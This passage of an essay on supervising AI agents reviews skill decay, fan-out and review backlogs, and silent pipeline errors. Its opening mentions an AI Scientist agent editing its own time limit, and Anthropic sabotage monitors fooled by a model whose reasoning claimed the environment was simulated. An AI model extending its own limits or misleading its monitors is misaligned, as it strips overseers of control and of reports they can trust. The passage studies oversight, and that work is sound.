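An agent has a few settings of this kind, such as which folders it can change, whether it needs approval and whether it can reach the internet. A display can show these settings, but they don't determine what the agent will do within the limits they set. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that users hand over discretion as well as action. An agent makes its own plan and revises it when it meets an error or a gap in the data. Nobody can list all these plans in advance, so users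 cannot learn them all as pilots learn modes.

Users can still learn an agent's habits. A researcher may know that her agent usually asks before deleting files and tends to fill missing values with averages. But a new model or an unusual file can make the agent behave differently.

The settings display can also be wrong. If a panel in Anthropic's tests had only repeated the intended configuration, it would have shown "no internet" throughout every run. A small program that regularly tried to reach an outside address would have revealed the connection within minutes. Supervisors therefore need displays that show the system's measured state as well as its settings.

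The agent's own description of its plan is the closest thing the supervisor has to a mode display for it. The description helps when it is accurate, but it can also pass a mistake on to the supervisor. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Staff who already believed it was simulated might well have accepted that reasoning too.

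Formal comparison remains useful for checking the limits around an agent. A designer can assume that the agent might take any action its permissions allow, rather than predict its plan, and search for a sequence of actions that leads to a state the supervisor thinks is impossible. For the AI Scientist, such a search would find a very short sequence in which the agent edits its own time limit. For the hospital study, it could show whether an agent can overwrite the original patient files, but not whether the agent will choose a sensible way to match patient numbers.

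## How skills fade when the machine does the work

A supervisor who notices that an automated system has done something odd still has to work out why, and may have to finish the task by hand. Bainbridge warned that these skills fade when a machine does the daily work and people stop practicing. Later research suggests that how much skill people lose depends on the kind of skill and on whether they ever had it.

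Movement skills, such as steering an aircraft or pipetting small volumes evenly, can fade with disuse. So can thinking skills, such as tracking an aircraft's position or working out why a merge lost 1,100 patients. People who start work after the automation arrives may never acquire either kind. A researcher who merged patient files by hand for ten years might lose that skill, but her new doctoral student, who has only ever asked an agent to do it, never learned it. NASA slides on airline accidents similarly list atrophied skills separately from general skills that pilots never properly learned. A refresher may revive a faded skill, but a newcomer has to learn it from the beginning.

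### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. They expressed the loss as

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores.

A d of −1 means the average person scored one standard deviation lower after the break than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of people would have scored higher than that at the end of training.

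| Length of break | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The paper's abstract reports an average skill loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, although its detailed results give 1.27. Both figures are large, but the average loss does not grow steadily with time. People seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two or three months, probably because the studies with short breaks used different tasks from those with long breaks. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how long a supervisor can safely go without practice.

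Skills also faded more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75 across all lengths of break. Accuracy declined more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). This suggests that people returning to a task may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, which they are less likely to notice than slowness. The loss was also more than twice as large when the later test took place under different conditions from the training, as a real failure usually does, though only four results covered such tests.

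These comparisons mix short breaks with long ones, because Arthur and colleagues had too few results to separate them. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010), a later meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

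The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimated that, without practice, people lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. But it covered only skills that involve movement, so its estimates may fit a technician who operates instruments by hand better than a researcher who chooses statistical models.

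### Airline pilots without their automation

The people in those studies stopped doing the task altogether, whereas a supervisor keeps watching a machine do it. Watching might be enough to preserve some skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

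Casner and colleagues first tested hand flying. The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and some by hand without it. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying without either aid, yet as a group they held their course almost perfectly. On arrivals, they strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot and 15% with no aids, a difference that could be due to chance. Their manual flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact.

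The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of their position. Without the flight management computer and its map, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. All but one remembered how to tune the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. They no longer checked the chart, worked out where they were or decided what to do next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

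Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

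Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the others, which still worked, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. A researcher would make the same kind of mistake if she remarked that 2,900 records seemed low and carried on without comparing the hospitals' counts.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings while sorting out the false airspeeds (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation does, but not if they let their minds wander. The correlations also fit a simpler explanation, that people who concentrate poorly perform poorly whatever has happened to their skills.

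The experiment has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who fly with little automation, so it shows where pilots of automated aircraft are weak but not whether automation is the cause. Most of the pilots did not know the airport, and the co-pilot had been told not to offer help, which may have made the tasks harder than usual. Still, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but their memory for procedures was much worse.

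### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to take over.

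The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to the BEA passages in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, flying at high altitude in turbulence had led to excessive control movements. When the last values were recorded, the nose was still 16 degrees up and the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

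Being able to hold altitude by hand on a clear day would have given the Air France crew only a small part of what they needed. A pilot who practises hand flying usually chooses when to disconnect the autopilot and has working instruments. This crew had to take control at 35,000 feet while working out which readings to believe and how to divide the work. Investigators quoted in the magazine Flying found that the problem "completely surprised" the crew. The BEA found that in the minute after the autopilot disconnected, the crew's failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation each made the other worse.

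The displays did not directly show the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, which determines whether they stall. The crew may have taken the stall warnings for false alarms or mistaken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed (AeroSafety World, 2012). The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

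The investigators found that the pilots made wrong control inputs, failed to understand the stall and were poorly prepared for this kind of emergency. Later writers often go further and treat the accident as deskilling, in which pilots lost an ability because computers had taken over the work that used it. The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447* describes modern pilots as so dependent on their computers that they are helpless in such a crisis, and News Tribune stresses over-reliance on automated signals.

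Roger Rapoport, who wrote a book about the crash, told The Independent that modern pilots "are not trained to fly at high altitude". If that was true of the co-pilots, they had never learned the skill, which is a different problem from losing it through automation. To show that automation had eroded their skills, an investigator would need to know how well they could have handled the same failure before they spent years flying automated aircraft.

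Casner and colleagues' test with false airspeeds resembles the Air France failure, and 15 of their 16 pilots also came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning. Unlike the Air France co-pilot, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when the warning first sounded. Half the pilots resolved the problem with no more than two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Even very experienced pilots evidently differ a great deal in how well they handle this problem, but the test does not show how many of the weaker ones had once been better.

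### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike the aviation studies, medical studies have a record of how people performed before the automation arrived. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

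Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI for some examinations. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

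The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or periods to AI. The review notes that the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate. Three months on either side is too short to rule these out. The review found no other direct evidence on how clinicians' unaided performance changes after they use AI.

A Norwegian study from June 2026 did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

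| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with an adjusted figure of 0.69 in the Polish study. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among these doctors, but don't rule out a smaller one.

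The studies also measured different situations. In Poland, doctors were using AI in some examinations during the months when researchers measured their work without it, whereas doctors in Norway no longer had the system. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using AI. If so, a doctor might search less carefully because she is used to having help, rather than because she has forgotten how to search. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI, which is consistent with this explanation.

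Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the system, because it had not raised their detection rate. Pedersen and colleagues also counted polyps of a certain size instead of confirmed adenomas, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unassisted detection over three years, although ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden one.

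### Newcomers who learn with AI

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but showed no clear benefit or harm afterwards. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

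A polyp detector shows trainees where to look but leaves them to examine the spot, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learn when they have such an assistant. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. A random half could use a chat assistant, built on the older model GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct solutions.

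All the participants then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors). The group that had been given AI earlier scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading code, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

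People with AI were not significantly faster on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes thinking about and typing their questions. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

People without AI probably learned more because they had to deal with more errors. They typically met three, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. They had to learn what they had got wrong before they could finish. People who typed out the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so thinking, rather than typing, apparently helped people learn.

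Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
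| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who let the AI write everything finished faster than the group without AI, which averaged 23 minutes, but they learned little. Those who asked for explanations took about as long as people without AI and did much better on the quiz. However, the highest average comes from only two people, and everyone chose their own approach. A curious or able programmer may ask more questions and remember more, and someone who is already lost may ask the AI to fix one error after another. The scores therefore do not show that a person who delegates everything would learn as much as the top group by adding a few questions.

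Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' view that the experiment proves AI makes people slower and less capable. The results do not support the claim about speed, and the experiment measured learning during a single hour with a library that the participants had no need to use again. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which require even less participation than a chat assistant, but they did not test one. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells such agents, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme, so the result at least runs against the company's interest.

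*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is often cited alongside this experiment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, summarise its finding that people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of the work. The study also reported weaker connectivity between regions of the brain, but this may only mean that people think less while a machine does part of the work. People can also forget an essay without losing the ability to write one, so the study is weak evidence about lasting effects on skill.

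### The skills a research supervisor needs

Someone supervising a data pipeline needs to judge whether a method suits the question, read the code that implements it and recognise a result that cannot be right. The experiments tested some of these abilities much more than others.

None of these studies tested how well people choose a method. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had to decide what came next, but a published chart gave the correct answer. A researcher often has several defensible options, such as measuring trading volume in dollars or in shares, and has to know how each would affect the result. Agents now make many of these choices, and we don't yet know whether researchers become worse at judging such choices.

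Shen and Tamkin tested code reading, but among people new to a library. Experienced programmers might keep the skill for years without much practice, or lose it quickly. Some are already practising less. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This change in how an expert works could lead to skill decay, but the quote is not a measurement of it. The quiz's widest gap, in debugging, may matter more for supervision, because a supervisor must debug after discovering that a run has gone wrong.

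Recognising an implausible result depends partly on perception and partly on knowledge of the subject. The colonoscopy studies measured perception in doctors who knew what an adenoma looks like. A wrong estimate of a drug's effect has no characteristic appearance, so to suspect one, a researcher has to know roughly how long patients stay in hospital, which hospitals treat the most severe cases and how large an effect similar drugs have had.

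Researchers pick up much of this knowledge while cleaning data and fixing failed analyses, which are among the first jobs they hand to an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who learn a task with AI may never gain the expertise they need to oversee it. Shen and Tamkin's results make this plausible for programming, but one hour of learning is weak evidence of what a scientist fails to acquire over several years. Casner and colleagues' study of pilots also suggests that suspicion alone is not enough. Nearly all the pilots noticed each faulty instrument, but about a third did not look at the working one beside the other seat.

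## How many automated runs one person can supervise

A researcher who knows enough to question a result also needs time to examine it. The hospital analysis was a single run, but with agents the researcher could start ten variants before going home, and each would eventually need her attention. Robotics engineers faced the same problem when they wanted one person to control several machines.

### Fan-out

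The number of machines one person can control effectively is called fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula that earlier researchers proposed for ground robots:

number of systems = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore that performance.

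Suppose each analysis can run for 45 minutes before it needs 15 minutes of a researcher's attention. While one is running, she has time to attend to three others, so she can supervise 45/15 + 1 = 4 analyses. If she also needs ten minutes to recall what each run was doing, the time she spends on each, called the interaction time, rises to 25 minutes and the number falls to 45/25 + 1 = 2.8. Cummings and Mitchell include recall in interaction time and could not measure it separately, because mouse clicks don't show when someone has remembered where things stood.

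More capable automation increases neglect time, which seems to let one person supervise many more runs, but it can also leave more work to check after each one. For eight-hour runs, the formula gives 33 if each needs 15 minutes of attention, but only nine if the researcher needs an hour to reconstruct and judge what the agent did.

Neglect time is also hard to know for a data analysis. A merge that drops 1,100 patients can put the run below an acceptable standard within minutes, even if the agent doesn't ask for input for six hours. A researcher who uses six hours as the neglect time will overestimate how many runs she can supervise.

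### Waiting for a busy or unaware supervisor

The basic formula assumes that a machine gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version is

number of systems = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

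If each run waits ten minutes in a queue and another 15 because the researcher hasn't noticed that it needs attention, the number of runs she can supervise falls from 2.8 to 45/(25 + 25) + 1 = 1.9.

Runs queue for the researcher's attention even when their number is within the limit given by the basic formula. Four runs, each with 45 minutes of neglect time and 15 of interaction time, keep her fully occupied only if they need her one after another, with no overlaps or gaps. If both times vary randomly around these averages, as in a standard queueing model, a run waits an average of about 16 minutes each time it needs her.

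Cummings and Mitchell tested the extended formula with 12 people, nine of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13. They used one of four scheduling aids:

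- a text table
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline on which the computer pointed out busy periods and suggested changes
- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds

Waits that people had not noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. The unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, where the total includes time drones waited while someone was working on them. In the harder session, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. The smallest drop, 36%, occurred when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, leaving people to veto its mistakes and change the drones' routes.

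The aid that suggested changes worked badly under heavy load. People spent their spare moments rearranging the schedule to remove busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of the drones. Long queues then formed late in the session, when several drones needed difficult new plans. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these people were not controlling their four drones effectively.

Only three people used each aid, so the differences between aids are uncertain, and the aid had no statistically significant overall effect on unnoticed waiting. The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing, so the count may include waits in which the person had seen the problem and was thinking about it. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission. The percentages can't be applied directly to a laboratory, but they suggest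 that counting only the minutes a supervisor spends working can greatly overstate her capacity.

Waiting for a supervisor is also less harmful for an analysis agent than for a drone, which may fly into danger. An agent that has paused to ask a question loses only time. An unnoticed fault is more serious, because the agent keeps working and bases later steps on the damaged data.

### When results arrive faster than reviews

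Fan-out applies to machines that stop and wait for their supervisor, so the number waiting can't exceed the number she started. Many pipelines deliver a result and begin the next run without waiting, and the results pile up for review.

Suppose results arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, and one reviewer can clear an average of μ per hour. If review times also vary at random (following an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long), the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who clears four an hour, the formula gives these long-run averages:

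| Results arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until reviewed | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours | 9 |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 39 |
| 4 or more | 100% | No stable limit | No stable limit |

Going from 3 results an hour to 3.6 adds 20% to the work but makes the delay two and a half times as long. The reviewer can't use quiet periods to get ahead on results that haven't arrived, and when she has little slack, each burst takes longer to clear. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average delay at 3.6 an hour would fall to about 1 hour 22 minutes, still more than five times the length of a review.

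A manager who tries to keep reviewers fully busy will therefore create an endless backlog. People may also work less well even before they are fully busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. For this reviewer, that threshold is 2.8 results an hour.

When too many results arrive, the reviewer can slow the runs, review a sample or review less deeply. Suppose six results arrive every hour, a full review takes 15 minutes, and she wants to spend 45 minutes of each hour reviewing. She could slow the runs to three results an hour, which halves the output. She could fully review every second result and accept the others unread, or she could spend 7.5 minutes on each of the six.

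The search curve in Lijo's model of checking lets a supervisor compare sampling with shallow review. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a 15-minute review finds 95% of errors and a 7.5-minute review finds 78%. For the same total time, reviewing half the results thoroughly catches 48% of all errors, while reviewing all of them briefly catches 78%.

If a reviewer spends the first five minutes of every review recalling what the run was for, the ranking reverses, and thorough reviews of half the results catch more of the errors (43%) than brief reviews of all of them (39%). If that half is chosen at random, the reviewer can also estimate how often the results are wrong.

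### One firm that doubled its output

Software companies record in detail who reviewed what, so they offer some of the best evidence on what happens when output grows faster than people can review it. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

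The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues link an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, and the data don't show how much of it came from AI.

The total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company mostly closed the gap with automated review.

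| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but it is hard to see why the share of changes that deserved a comment would have halved just as the workload doubled.

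Overload explains this pattern better than misplaced trust in AI does. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and were no less likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, without more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret the delay as a backlog among reviewers whose capacity hadn't grown.

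### What reversions fail to show

The firm's measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the earlier human review may have found little, in which case the firm lost less protection than the fall in coverage suggests.

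A reversion only happens when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so a firm where people check changes less closely could have more faults without more reversions. Programmers can also leave a faulty change in place and fix it with another. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

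Because the measure is a percentage of all pull requests, it fell as volume grew, even though the number of reversions per developer rose 1.4 times. Reversions are also a poor measure of whether code that works today will be hard to maintain. Most of the AI-written code arrived in the last months of the study, so slow problems had little time to appear. In a research pipeline, nobody would reverse the merge that lost 1,100 patients until someone noticed they were missing.

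The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, because it set no limits on spending for the tools and had many new code repositories. He and his colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on its reviewers may also be greater than is typical, since companies whose output grows less will have less to review.

### Thinner review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues covered many more organisations in less detail, measuring code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, regular contributors submitted 183% more code at the median.

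The share of pull requests that a person reviewed stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Human comments per 1,000 lines still fell in both groups, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others.

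These figures suggest that reviewers are writing a similar number of comments on much more code. A contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code and receives 46% as many comments per line gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of pull requests, but the result is similar to the firm's, where the typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews as before.

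Comments per line may have fallen for reasons other than reduced attention. AI may write longer code for the same task or include more routine tests that need little discussion, and automated reviewers may catch small mistakes that people used to point out. The division between AI-written and other code is also unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests and call this a minimum, so the "other" group probably contains a good deal of AI-written code. They call the decline suggestive of reduced attention. The paper uses it to support a proposal for comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to explain their work to independent auditors.

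Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point of the later period. Part of the drop came from changes in which repositories were active. Among repositories active throughout, the typical human review rate was 40%.

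Reviewers are also using AI to cope with their workload. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Interviews suggested that growing volume may lead people to adopt AI review, rather than AI review making the volume harder to manage. If so, reviewers who start using AI because they have no time may also have little time to check its comments.

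### AI laboratories

AI companies are automating their own research too. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. The estimate uses a scale of automation from the research group Epoch AI.

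A task counts as "led" by Claude if Claude completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The 26% is therefore work with a human supervisor. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand what they approve. It also leaves out how many tasks each person supervises at once and how long they spend on each, so the estimate can't show whether anyone has exceeded the limits of fan-out.

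Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will hold back AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A researcher at OpenAI who posts as roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output, though people were still reading the code themselves one or one and a half model generations earlier. These two people's remarks don't show how common the experience is.

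Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where people manage by exception, stepping in only when something appears to need them. In the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run and Claude starts most of them. By the basic fan-out formula, if a person supervises 500 agents and gives each one minute of attention at a time, each agent must be able to work acceptably alone for more than eight hours. Managing by exception is meant to avoid this requirement by reserving attention for the agents that need it. It resembles the most automated condition in the drone experiment, where operators still failed to notice that drones needed attention often enough to reduce estimated capacity by a third.

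The work itself is also speeding up. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

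Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene in their agents' work, but neither publishes a measure of how well staff understand what the agents produce. The intervention rate is a poor substitute because it would fall if agents made fewer mistakes, but also if supervisors stopped checking the work.

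## Errors that pass unnoticed through research pipelines

A supervisor with plenty of time to review a run can still miss an error in it. The merge that lost 1,100 patients produced a silent error, a fault that leaves the output plausible and triggers no failed check or warning. A person could notice an agent trying to extend its own time limit, but a silent error gives no such sign, and several features of pipelines keep it hidden.

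### How a pipeline hides a fault

Most steps check only the form of their input, if they check it at all. The statistical model in the hospital study needs a table with one row per patient and numbers in certain columns. An incomplete table of 2,900 patients from four hospitals meets that requirement, and nothing in it records how many patients there should have been.

Later steps in a pipeline can hide values that looked odd in the raw data. Suppose one ward records stays in hours instead of days, so 29 of the 2,900 patients appear to have stayed 120 days when they stayed five. Anyone who saw one of those rows might question it. But if the true average for all patients is five days, the mistake raises it to only about 6.2, which looks normal.

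Programs usually stop only when they can't continue, for example because a file is missing. A number that is wrong but possible doesn't prevent the next calculation, so the program reports no error. Physical experiments have the same problem. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) describes scripted measurements at large research facilities that continue after a sample has degraded and collect scientifically worthless data.

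The fault can then spread to the noon analysis and, if the researcher shares the merged file, to other research groups. Those groups have never seen the five original files, so they are even less likely to notice that one hospital is missing.

### The odds of a fully correct run

A pipeline can be unreliable even when each of its steps is reliable. If each of n steps independently goes wrong with probability e, the whole run is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 20 steps that are each right 99% of the time, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so roughly 18 runs in 100 contain at least one error.

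If each of n steps independently has an error rate e, and checks catch and correct a share q of the errors, the chance of a correct run is [1 − e(1 − q)]ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, checks that catch and correct half the errors cut that rate to 0.5% and raise the share of correct 20-step runs to 90%.

| Steps, each right 99% of the time | No checks | Checks catch half the errors | Checks catch 95% of the errors |
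|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 95% |

A laboratory that wants 99% of its 20-step runs to be correct therefore needs checks that catch about 95% of errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught only 82% of mistyped numbers.

These figures assume that steps and checks fail independently, but shared assumptions can make them fail together. If one misunderstanding about patient numbers affects several steps, the errors cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case where all 20 steps fail together or not at all, 99% of runs are fully correct, but the remaining 1% may be very hard to recognise because the results of all the steps are consistent with one another.

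Shared assumptions do more harm when they affect the checks. Two independent checks that each catch half the errors let a quarter through, so 95% of 20-step runs are correct. If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first one misses, the figure is 90%, the same as with one check. A check that shares the faulty step's assumption may catch none of its errors. For example, a program that lists the expected patients using the merge's rule about leading zeros would leave out the same 1,100 people and report that nobody was missing.

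### A reversed sign in protein structures

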